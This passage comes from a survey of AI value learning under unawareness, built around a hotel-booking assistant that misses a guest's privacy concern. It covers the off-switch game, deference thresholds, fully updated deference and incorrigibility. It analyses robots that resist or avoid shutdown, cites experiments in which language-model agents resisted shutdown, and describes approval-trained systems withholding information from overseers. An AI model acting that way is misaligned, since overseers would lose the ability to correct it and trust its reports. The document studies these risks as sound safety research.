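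In the barley example, the agent reached a near-optimal policy even when it never discovered some variables. In one run it missed "infestation" and drew an arrow straight from the number of insects to the yield. The arrow absorbed the effect of the missing variable, as the weight on comfort did, but this did no harm because the agent could still predict yields well enough to choose the right treatment. Absorbing a missing variable's effect causes problems when the relationship between the old and new features changes, for example when comfortable hotels stop selling data.

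These early results come from a favourable setup in which the expert was never wrong and understood the whole problem, and the agent could recognise each new concept as soon as she named it.

### Later work from Edinburgh

Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extended the method to tasks that take several steps and described the growth of the hypothesis space as a kind of reverse Bayesianism. They considered two other ways to handle the missing past values. The agent could estimate them statistically, but it would have to go through its whole history repeatedly, or it could use recent data to score models that include the new variable and all the data to score older models.

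They rejected the second option because it favours whichever model is scored on less data. Suppose one model is scored on the last 10 choices and another on 100 choices, and both give each choice a probability of 0.8. The first model's total score is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1, which is roughly 500 million times the second's, although both predict equally well. The hotel assistant would make this mistake if it scored "privacy" only on bookings with a known data policy and "price" on all bookings.

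So Innes and Lascarides again discarded the old data and turned what the agent had learned into a prior. They also kept its value estimate for each state, in effect assuming that the new factor makes no difference until the agent has evidence about it. They compared this agent with one that started over at each discovery, first on a small task in which a robot fetches coffee and then on a factory task with 774,144 combinations of states and actions. Both agents learned to behave nearly optimally, but the one that started over took longer.

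This default would be risky for the hotel assistant. After hearing about data sales, it would keep valuing hotel X at 18 until it saw how a booking turned out. The robot could learn by trial and error without serious harm, but Alice would lose 60 from a booking if she cares about privacy.

*SECURE* (Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to follow an instruction containing an unfamiliar concept. A user tells it to put "the two granny smith apples" in a basket, but the robot cannot tell one kind of apple from another. It can ask to be shown an example, or start work and accept corrections. It chooses by weighing how much it expects to learn from a question against the reward it expects from acting immediately.

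The robot also works out what each message implies. "The two granny smiths" implies there are exactly two. If four apples look equally likely, each has a 0.5 probability of being a granny smith. If the user then corrects the robot for picking up one of them, the probability for each of the other three rises to two-thirds, because two of those three must be granny smiths. A robot that only recorded the correction would leave them at 0.5. Each message can change what the robot concludes from earlier ones.

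Rubavicius and colleagues tested a real robot on four arrangements of apples in all 24 possible orders. Its average final score was 0.47, compared with −3.45 for a robot that asked questions but ignored their logical implications and −3.70 for one that only accepted corrections. It was only slightly better at recognising the apples, scoring about 52% compared with 45% and 51%. Much of its advantage came from asking to see both apples at once, which took one question and avoided several wrong picks. The robot had to learn what an instruction meant, whereas the hotel assistant has to learn how much Alice cares about something she never mentioned.

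### What an omitted feature can cost

Leaving out a feature does more damage as a system gets better at pursuing the features it knows about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, getting more of one means getting less of another.

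In their example, a company cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The recommendation system optimises only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can go below zero, and revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources, total utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. An overseer who checked only the early results would think the objective was good.

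Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the resources to improve an attribute in its objective. They also give conditions under which the person's loss has no limit, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, it must be impossible to keep total utility above a fixed level while any attribute grows or shrinks without bound.

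These results assume that the objective never changes. In the same model, a person who keeps revising the objective as resources shift can end up better off. However, more data may not help without new features. Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a robot learning from a person's orders can keep making mistakes indefinitely if its model leaves out something the person values.

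Adding the missing feature doesn't remove the danger either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people do. Like people's real values, these objectives always rise when any attribute improves. Suppose the possible outcomes are bounded, and that in at least one of them, worth η or less to people, no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Then some objective of this kind will lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to an outcome worth no more than η to people.

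For example, a restaurant's AI system might be rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it could serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A designer who adds "privacy" but keeps a distorted weight for "comfort" risks the same kind of error.

Cross and colleagues also consider tests that compare the system's values with people's values. In a railway example with four outcomes, the system's values match people's for three of them, but it gives the fourth, a train crash, the highest value. It passes any test that allows one disagreement in four, and then causes the crash. When outcomes vary continuously, any test that allows some error, however small, will pass some disastrous objective, because the disagreement can be confined to a tiny region around the worst outcome.

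They prove that such objectives exist but don't show that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be fairly safe. The results also concern unlimited optimisation, whereas an assistant choosing among ten hotels has little room to find a disastrous extreme. Still, the results give a designer a reason to refit the trade-offs before using the same objective in a much more capable system.

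### Adding a criterion to old judgements

How a new criterion affects old judgements depends on what those judgements recorded. Suppose people grade a language model's answers for accuracy and clarity, with one point for each, and the developer then adds a point for citing sources. An old answer that was accurate and clear but cited nothing scored 2/2. A new answer that is accurate and cites its sources but is unclear gets 2/3. If the old score stands, training will favour the old answer, although both meet two of the three criteria. The developer can usually fix this by rescoring the old answer as 2/3, because the text is still available. The farming agent could not go back to look for fungus.

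If people gave only an overall preference between two answers, they may already have taken sources into account, so the developer should keep their choices and refit the weights that explain them. Adding a bonus for sources could count the same concern twice.

Reweighting is a third option. Merker and colleagues' first robot gave extra weight to the feature it had asked about, while the robot in their follow-up discarded what it had learned about that feature. Both methods leave the other features' weights open to absorption unless the robot refits them too.

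### Rescoring, asking again or starting over

Rescoring takes the least work of the options if the record contains the new feature and the feature varied enough. In the example, the plain hotel sold data in 20 of the 100 bookings, which let the assistant separate comfort from privacy. From the other 80 alone, it could infer only that the weight of comfort minus the weight of privacy is −0.97. A comfort weight of 1 and a privacy weight of 1.97 would fit those bookings exactly as well as −0.97 and 0.

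The assistant could then ask Alice to choose between hotels with the same data policy but different levels of comfort. If she chooses the more comfortable one 15 times out of 20, the weight of comfort is ln(15/5) = 1.10. Together with the 80 old bookings, this gives privacy a weight of 2.07. Asking works best here as a supplement to the old record, because the assistant needs to ask only for the missing comparisons.

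If nobody recorded the data policies, the assistant must decide how much to trust its old weight. Suppose it knows only that Alice took the comfortable hotel in 41 of 100 bookings, and then observes the same 20 new choices. It could count the old bookings in full, drop them, or summarise them as 10 bookings in the same proportions, as Innes and colleagues' method does.

| Old bookings count as | Estimated weight of comfort |
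|---|---|
| 100 bookings | −0.13 |
| 10 bookings | 0.56 |
| None | 1.10 |

The complete record gave 0.99, so starting over comes closest. Conservativity helped in the Edinburgh experiments, but it hurts here because the old weight had absorbed so much of the missing feature's effect. Starting over is imprecise, though, since an estimate from 20 choices has a standard error of about 0.5. If the designer has reason to think comfort and data policy were only weakly related, the summary is probably the better choice.

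Before rescoring, the designer should also check what Alice could see when she booked. If the booking page never showed data policies, they could not have affected her choices. Rescoring would then tend to give privacy a weight near zero, however much she cares about it, so the assistant would have to tell her about the policies and ask how much they matter to her.

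## Deciding whether the system should still defer

However carefully the assistant relearns Alice's values, it may still have them wrong. It can defer to her by proposing hotel X and abiding by her decision, instead of booking it at once. Deferring takes some of her time, so the assistant needs a reason to do it. Whether it has one depends on its list of hypotheses.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It moves first, and can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer. If it defers, it announces the action and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

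"The Off-Switch Game" proves that with a rational human, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good (U > 0) or bad (U < 0).

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, then, deferring is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human would stop a bad action and allow a good one.

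The same comparison gives the size of the gain. A robot that would otherwise have acted gains only when the human stops a bad action, so its gain is

P(U < 0) × (the average loss when U < 0).

A robot that would otherwise have switched itself off gains P(U > 0) times the average benefit when U > 0 by deferring. In Russell's hotel case, Alice's utility is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so there is a 0.4 chance of a loss, and the average loss is 20. Deferring gains 8 over booking. Neth also considers a more confident Rob, who thinks her utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring 40.5, so he still has a slight reason to ask.

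The result depends on the human's decision being connected to U. If lightning might switch the robot off at random, waiting to see whether it strikes would give the robot an average of the values of acting and switching off, which is never higher than the larger of the two.

### How a missing hypothesis removes the reason to ask

Before the hotel assistant considers "privacy", it is unsure what Alice values but sure that she would approve of booking hotel X, which is worth +10 under "price" and +30 under "comfort". Booking and deferring each have an expected value of 18, so the assistant should book without asking if asking has any downside. Uncertainty about Alice's values gives the assistant a reason to defer only if the action would be bad under at least one hypothesis on its list.

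The new hypothesis gives the system a reason to defer. Assume for now that Alice knows what hotel X does with her data, so she would refuse the booking if she cared about privacy. If the system's credence in "privacy" is one-sixth, booking at once is worth 5. Deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.333 × 30 = 15, because her refusal replaces the −60 with 0.

If "privacy" has credence p and is a rival to both old hypotheses, booking without asking is worth 18(1 − p) − 60p and deferring is worth 18(1 − p). Deferring therefore gains 60p as long as booking without asking is better than doing nothing. If it is worse, the assistant would otherwise do nothing, so deferring gains the 18(1 − p) expected from her approval.

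| Credence in "privacy" | Value of booking at once | Value of deferring | Gain over the better of booking and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 1/60 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.23 | 0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | −21 | 9 | 9 |

If asking takes 1 unit of Alice's time, it is worthwhile once the credence in "privacy" passes 1/60. The hypothesis needs a starting weight of only about 0.009 to reach that credence after her recorded choice. The decision to ask is therefore much easier than the decision to book. The two species-sampling rules gave starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2, which led to different decisions about booking, but both are far above 0.009 and so justify asking.

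The assistant doesn't need to settle how to redescribe its old hypotheses either. If "privacy" was part of "comfort" all along, acting is worth 3 and deferring 13, so the gain is again 10. Acting and deferring have the same results whenever Alice would approve, so the gain depends only on the credence in "privacy" and the size of the loss. Misjudging the loss would matter more. If a booking at X were worth −6 to a guest who cares about privacy, the gain at one-sixth would be 1, and the assistant would only break even by asking.

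Quiggin (2016) distinguishes the value of becoming aware of a possibility from the value of information, and proves that under certain conditions the two add up to a constant. In the hotel example at one-sixth, awareness is worth nothing if the assistant cannot ask Alice, because it would still book. Awareness helps only because it gives the assistant a reason to ask her a question that had seemed pointless before.

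### Overseers who make mistakes

People also approve things they should have refused and refuse things they would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever she values. Let G be the expected benefit from the cases where the booking is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. Acting is worth G − L, and deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. If acting is better than doing nothing, deferring beats it when

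ε < L / (G + L).

With "privacy" at one-sixth, G is 15 and L is 10, so the assistant should defer even if Alice is wrong nearly 40% of the time. Without "privacy", L is 0, and any chance of a mistake is a reason not to ask.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives a threshold for when a robot should defer to a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's beliefs about the action's value, U, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/τ)), where a higher τ means a more random decision. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2τ). If μ is 10 and σ is 20, the robot should defer as long as τ is at most 20. At τ = 20, the person would approve an action worth 10 only 62% of the time. If σ is 10, τ can be at most 5, so the person would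 have to approve the same action at least 88% of the time. A robot that becomes more certain therefore needs a more reliable overseer to justify deferring, even if its certainty comes from a list of hypotheses that leaves something out.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that robots that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. They still defer as a group if the value of two actions taken together is the sum of the actions' separate values, but they may not if the actions interact.

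### When more information does not help

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which holds that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. An agent can still make its original choice after learning something new, and it will switch only if the evidence makes another option look better.

Neth points out that Good's theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will conditionalise on evidence. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because they also give extra weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Agents without precise credences may avoid information too. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine would only approximate it, and a sophisticated one would know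 that its updating could go wrong. Neth argues that any positive chance of such a failure makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

Awareness growth seems to create a similar gap in the guarantee, although Neth does not draw this conclusion. Good's theorem covers answers that the agent can list in advance and condition on. But Alice may raise a concern that the assistant has never represented and so cannot condition on. Suppose the assistant expects a 10% chance that her answer will lead it to cancel the booking. Under its present hypotheses, every such cancellation loses 18, so listening to her is worth only 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. An assistant that is sure its list is complete could therefore see a conversation with Alice as a risk to a good booking.

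The value refinement theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) does not close this gap. Its averaging condition fails here because the assistant expects Alice's answers to lower the booking's value on average.

Neth also objects that signals can mislead even an agent that satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Alice may lie or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. For the confident Rob, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so he should book without asking if the chance of a wrong signal exceeds about 1.2%.

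Rob still values information in this case, because learning from Alice is different from deferring to her. If he only listens, he can hear her refuse and book anyway, an option he gives up by deferring. With a 2% chance of a wrong signal, deferring is worth about 39.7. Listening is worth 40, the same as not listening, because he would book whatever she said.

The off-switch game was meant to make a robot safe even when nobody could specify its goals correctly, but Neth sees no reason to think that specifying the right credences is easier than specifying the right goals. One could reply that a robot should not always defer to unreliable signals, and Neth accepts that Rob's decision is reasonable if his starting credences are. But the hotel assistant's credences were reasonable given its list, and it would still have overruled Alice on the one point where she knew better.

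### What each side can see

The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a perfectly rational human and a robot with the same goals do best if the robot sometimes acts without asking. The human wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot has written code that works on only one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

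| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This plan is worth 1. The robot does better by running the old code immediately and asking only about the new code. When asked, the human then knows that the robot has written the new code. She still approves only on version 2.0, and the plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

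Garber and colleagues found that a robot can defer less to a human who is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot should always ask if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the robot to run one kind of code without asking, because her extra knowledge makes a better division of labour possible. Letting the robot send the human a limited message can also reduce deference.

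They prove that always deferring is among the best plans if the robot observes nothing relevant that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. The hotel assistant could meet the second condition by showing Alice the hotel's data policy. But the proof assumes that both sides know every possible state and what it is worth, so it doesn't cover an assistant that has read the policy and sees no reason to mention it.

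### Fully updated deference

A different objection, whose best-known proponent is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns what happens as a robot learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with a robot that gives equal credence to three possible utility functions and has begun to act on the first. When its programmers try to switch it off, the robot infers that the first was wrong. It could then pursue a compromise between the other two, or let itself be switched off so that the humans can pursue whichever is correct. If no compromise scores well on both functions, the robot may prefer to be switched off, even if it thinks humans are less capable than it is.

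Arbital then adds another option, in which the robot avoids being switched off, studies the humans until it knows which function is correct, and pursues that function itself. With invented numbers, a compromise might achieve 50% of what is possible, the humans 70%, and the robot 95% once it has learned enough. The robot would then resist being switched off now because it can foresee what it will be able to do later.

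Giving the robot uncertainty that it cannot resolve doesn't help. The robot can learn which function is correct by watching humans if their behaviour reveals it. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the robot has no reason to expect them to do better than its own compromise. Once the robot can learn no more, it maximises the average over the remaining hypotheses, as the hotel assistant maximises its average of 18.

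Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, responded in an exchange with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that a robot would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. If they had left out the true goal but included a nearly identical one, people might still get 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He added that "keep observing" is an action the robot can propose. Unless the robot is certain that humans would allow it, under the original theorem it has a reason to ask.

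Yudkowsky answered that the robot can stop learning without being certain of anything. It stops when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and he expects that, under any learning rule people know how to state, its average goal at that point will be far from what people value. He accepted that a perfect rule would produce a robot nobody needed to stop, but said that if the rule contained a mistake, the robot would not let anyone correct it.

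Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what humans want. This could happen if a hypothesis is missing, since conditionalising on evidence cannot add it. If the list of hypotheses includes the truth, fading deference is mostly harmless. An assistant that has learned that Alice is happy to stay at hotel X can reasonably stop asking about it. But an assistant whose only hypotheses are "price" and "comfort" also becomes confident and stops asking, so it never hears the refusal that might have revealed its mistake.

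Awareness growth can give the system a reason to ask, since discovering "privacy" raises the gain from asking from 0 to 10. This partly supports Russell's side, because a learner that can revise its list is not stuck with its designer's omissions. But a system that has stopped asking has lost one of its best sources of such discoveries.

### A reward function with an error in it

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can have the same effect as a missing hypothesis. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's reward by interacting with her. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human if an unknown quantity θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made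 a sign error that causes the robot to value the risky action at 2 or +54.

The faulty robot is unsure about θ but prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order from the human can change its decision. In 5% of cases the human loses 50 as a result, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot thinks carrying on is better for every value of θ. The hotel assistant was in the same position when both of its hypotheses favoured booking.

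If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot that can avoid situations where the switch works will do so, which brings back the expected loss.

Carey considers two repairs. The first rewards the robot for shutting down, but then even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. The second compensates the robot for whatever it expects to lose by being shut down. The robot then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would make the robot slightly worse off, but avoids the switch if that would make it slightly better off. The programmers cannot count on avoidance making the robot worse off.

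Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should follow orders for a trial period, check how well its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the model does badly. Carey replied that the check can fail if the robot's categories are too coarse. Suppose Alice always ticks a box to refuse data sharing when she books hotel X. An assistant that records only "booked X" would predict her choices perfectly, pass the test, and then book without ticking the box.

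Milli and colleagues also proved that a robot does at least as well by departing from orders as by following them, provided that its beliefs about the human's reward are correct. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a flaw, as Carey holds. Both can be right, because independence is useful when the robot's model is sound and its overseer is unreliable, but people most need an off switch when the model is unsound.

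### Three policies for deferring

A designer could rely on the assistant's uncertainty among the reward hypotheses it already has, or add a catch-all with a negative value to represent unknown objections. The remaining option is a fixed rule that makes the assistant ask before certain actions, whatever its credences.

Suppose the assistant considers 100 bookings that each look worth 18, and asking Alice about a booking is worth −1. For some bookings, Alice has an objection that is not on the assistant's list, which makes the booking worth −60. She would raise the objection if asked. The assistant assumes that any unknown objection would mean a loss of 60, and it learns nothing from one booking to the next.

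| Policy | Total value with no hidden objections | Total value with five hidden objections |
|---|---|---|
| Listed hypotheses only | 1,800 | 1,410 |
| Reserve of 0.01 | 1,800 | 1,410 |
| Reserve of 0.1 | 1,700 | 1,610 |
| Fixed rule of always asking | 1,700 | 1,610 |

Relying on the listed hypotheses has no drawback if the list is complete, but it gives no protection against a missing hypothesis. A reserve helps only if it is large enough. With a reserve of 0.01, the assistant expects to gain 0.6 by asking and to lose more than that, so it books without asking, as it would with no reserve. The designer also has to guess how bad an unknown objection would be. Unknown advantages don't matter here, because the assistant would book anyway.

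A reserve may also shrink over time. Under De Morgan's rule, it falls below 1/60 after sixty guests, and the assistant then stops asking. London and Mohseni's stopping rule for costly refinement can have a similar effect. Stopping is sensible if the estimate of the gain from asking is sound. The designer could guard against a bad estimate by setting a minimum below which the reserve cannot fall, however many bookings pass uneventfully, but this is close to a fixed rule.

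Under a fixed rule, the designer decides in advance that asking is worthwhile. The calculation is the same, and always asking is worthwhile if more than one booking in 60 has a hidden objection. But the assistant's own list no longer affects whether it asks, so it still asks even if the list leaves out "privacy".

The difficulty is getting a capable system to keep to the rule. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and some incentive for the system to preserve it. Agrawal and colleagues mention other proposals, including objectives with a strict order of priority. If obeying the overseer came first, no expected benefit from a task could outweigh it. They also cite experiments in which language-model agents resisted shutdown so they could finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow it, so instructing a system to follow the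 rule may not be enough.

A fixed rule can also waste useful knowledge. In Garber and colleagues' example, a robot that always asked achieved 1 instead of 1.75. If Alice has to approve every trivial step, she may also start approving without looking, which would remove the benefit of asking.

It therefore makes sense to apply a fixed rule to actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo. For other actions, the assistant can weigh the value of asking, with a reserve that cannot shrink to zero. The designer cannot define the high-stakes actions using a concern they have not thought of. "Ask before sharing personal data" would have protected Alice, but a designer who had thought of that rule would probably have included "privacy" from the start. "Ask before booking an unfamiliar kind of hotel" is more general, but it relies on the assistant's own categories, which may not separate hotels that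 sell data from hotels that don't. "Ask before making any payment" avoids both problems, but it takes more of Alice's time.

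## When the system tells the overseer something new

Asking Alice before booking hotel X protects her only if she knows enough to object. The value of 15 for deferring assumed that she knew what the hotel does with her data. If she has no idea that hotels sell guests' data, she will see a cheap, comfortable room and approve it whatever she values. Deferring is then worth only 5, the same as booking without asking. If asking takes 1 unit of her time, the assistant would do better not to ask. But if it tells her about the data sales and then defers, she can refuse, and deferring is worth 15 again.

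The assistant may not know how much Alice knows. If she already knows about the data sales with probability a, deferring without telling her is worth 5 + 10a. Even if telling her takes 1 more unit of her time, it is still better unless she is at least 90% likely to know already. The message might also scare her into refusing a hotel she would have liked. Even then, telling her is better than not telling her as long as the message puts off fewer than two-thirds of the guests who would have been happy at X.

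These calculations assume that the assistant's goal is to do what is best for Alice. A system trained only to win approval instead has an incentive to say nothing, because she approves every time if it stays silent but only five times in six if it tells her.

### What silence reveals

Silence can be informative to someone who knows what is missing. Suppose a stay is worth 30 to a privacy-minded guest if the hotel deletes her data, 0 if it keeps the data and −60 if it sells them. She thinks each policy equally likely, and hotels can prove which one they have. At first she values a silent hotel at the average, −10, so hotels that delete data will say so. The remaining silent hotels are worth −30 on average, so those that keep data without selling them will say so too. Only hotels that sell data stay silent, so the guest can infer a silent hotel's policy.

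Economists call this unraveling. Unraveling fails if the guest has never thought about data policies, because she doesn't notice that anything is missing. Halpern and Piermont apply their model of growing awareness to a seller who can reveal a product's rating. If the seller reveals it, a buyer who was unaware of ratings becomes aware of them and then conditions on the rating. If the seller stays silent, the buyer's beliefs don't change, so every seller with a below-average rating prefers silence.

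In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper tested this kind of failure in the laboratory. A seller knew a good's quality on two dimensions and could disclose verifiable information before the buyer decided how many units to buy. In the unawareness treatment, the buyer was uncertain about one dimension and had no conception of the other. According to *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), the experiment supported the theory that unraveling may fail when buyers are unaware.

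Even people who know what is missing have to decide what the omission means. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a firm that sells in Boston and New York but tells investors only about New York. Investors who know about both cities can at least ask whether business is worse in Boston.

Competition for informed customers may not protect uninformed ones. In a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a monopolist sells to both aware and unaware consumers, and is less likely to disclose information when a larger share of them is unaware. Better targeting leads to more disclosure, because the firm can inform the aware consumers without informing the rest. Li, Peitz and Zhao suggest that a regulator may want to make disclosure mandatory. A designer could similarly require the hotel assistant to show the data policy of every hotel it proposes.

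*Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* distinguishes raising awareness, which introduces a new dimension, from disclosing information, which rules out values on a dimension the person already has in mind. If an assistant asks Alice whether she minds what hotels do with her data, it only raises her awareness. She then has to guess each hotel's policy, and may reject a hotel that protects her data. The assistant should therefore tell her the hotels' policies when it asks.

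### When a supplier widens the buyer's view

When someone who gains from a new consideration can choose whether to raise it, the fact that they raised it is also evidence. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a supplier might have, such as a government ordering a new weapon system or an economics professor having her house remodeled. The supplier knows his own cost per unit. Before the buyer offers him a choice of contracts, he can tell her that other costs are possible, but he cannot prove which cost is his.

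The buyer then asks which suppliers would have wanted to send that message. If some of the costs she had in mind would have made a supplier stay silent, she can rule them out. Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the costs she cannot rule out, so her credences in those costs keep their old ratios. For example, she might start with a credence of 1/2 in each of two costs and then hear of a third. If suppliers with either old cost could have sent the message, her credences in the two must stay equal, perhaps at 1/3 each. If she can rule one out, reverse Bayesianism doesn't constrain how she divides her credence between the other old cost and the new one.

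They restrict the rule because the supplier may have made the buyer aware of new possibilities for strategic reasons. If the buyer kept every old ratio between her credences, she could have to give credence to suppliers who would never have spoken. They note that the restriction is consistent with ordinary reverse Bayesianism, which applies only to possibilities with positive credence.

The supplier speaks or stays silent depending on which costs the buyer has missed. The table applies their formulas to a buyer who values q units at 50q − 0.25q², a function from one of their examples. The possible costs are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99 per unit. The buyer first gives equal credence to the two costs she knows about, then to all three after hearing of high costs.

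| What the buyer has missed | Supplier's true cost | Profit if he stays silent | Profit if he speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The high cost, 2.99 | 0.99 | 94.98 | 184.98 |
| The high cost, 2.99 | 1.99 | 0.94 | 90.94 |
| The high cost, 2.99 | 2.99 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The low cost, 0.99 | 0.99 | 188.96 | 0.98 |
| The low cost, 0.99 | 1.99 | 92.96 | 0 |
| The low cost, 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0 |

When the buyer has overlooked the possibility of a high cost, every supplier tells her about it. The expensive supplier would otherwise get no contract he could accept. The cheaper ones gain because the buyer has to pay them enough to stop them from posing as expensive, and this payment rises when an even higher cost is possible. When she has overlooked the possibility of a low cost, nobody tells her. If someone did, she would infer that he was the cheap supplier and lower the price to match his cost.

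Francetich and Schipper prove that these patterns partly hold for any number of costs. If the buyer has missed only high costs, every supplier with one of those costs tells her about all of them. If she has missed only low costs, no supplier speaks. But with more than three costs, a supplier whose cost she already knew about may keep quiet about higher ones. In their example with five costs, the cheapest supplier makes 278.98 by staying silent and 277.92 by speaking. Speaking earns him less because the buyer may conclude that only expensive suppliers would have spoken and stop offering a contract designed for him.

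They sum up their results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld." An overseer should expect similar behaviour from any system that gains when a task looks difficult. Such a system would readily mention a complication that justifies a larger budget but have less reason to mention a shortcut.

After hearing about one cost she had missed, the buyer may suspect that the supplier is hiding others. In the model she can do nothing about this suspicion because there are no other experts to ask, but an overseer can usually ask someone else.

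### Interpreting feedback from someone who missed something

A system that learns from Alice's approvals also has to account for what she thought she was approving. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes matching a person's feedback to what she believes the system did, instead of what it actually did. It describes an early experiment in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A learner that assumes they saw correctly will reward the hand for hovering, but one that models their beliefs can infer that they want it to grasp the ball.

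In the formal model, the person's feedback is a weighted sum of how strongly she believes each feature is present. The learner recovers the weights from this feedback, then applies them to the features' actual strengths.

Suppose a privacy-minded Alice scores three stays in equally comfortable rooms.

| Stay | Does the hotel sell her data? | What Alice believes | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | It does not | 30 |
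| B | No | It does not | 30 |
| C | Yes | It does, because the assistant told her | −60 |

From A and B alone, a learner that ignores her beliefs would conclude that data sales don't matter to her, while one that models her beliefs would infer nothing about data sales from the scores. With C included, the first learner has scores of 30 and −60 for stays that look identical to it, so its best compromise is to value comfort at 30 and data sales at −45. The second learner gets the correct weight of −90 for data sales because it accounts for the fact that she didn't know about them when she scored A.

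Telling Alice about data sales therefore protects her from one bad booking and can also help the system learn how much she minds them. Unless she sometimes believes that a hotel sells her data, the system cannot learn this from her scores. *Modeling Human Beliefs* calls a model "complete" when the feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour. This holds whenever the true features of each behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the person believed she saw.

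The evaluator who overlooks a vulnerability in one piece of code gives ambiguous feedback. Showing her a second piece whose vulnerability she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misreads the first. She therefore doesn't need to catch every flaw, but the observations must be varied enough for her to notice each relevant kind of flaw at least sometimes.

The learner also has to know what the person believed. Since nobody can list all of a person's concepts, *Modeling Human Beliefs* allows a substitute model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. If the substitute is also complete, the learner can recover the person's values from it without knowing exactly how she thinks.

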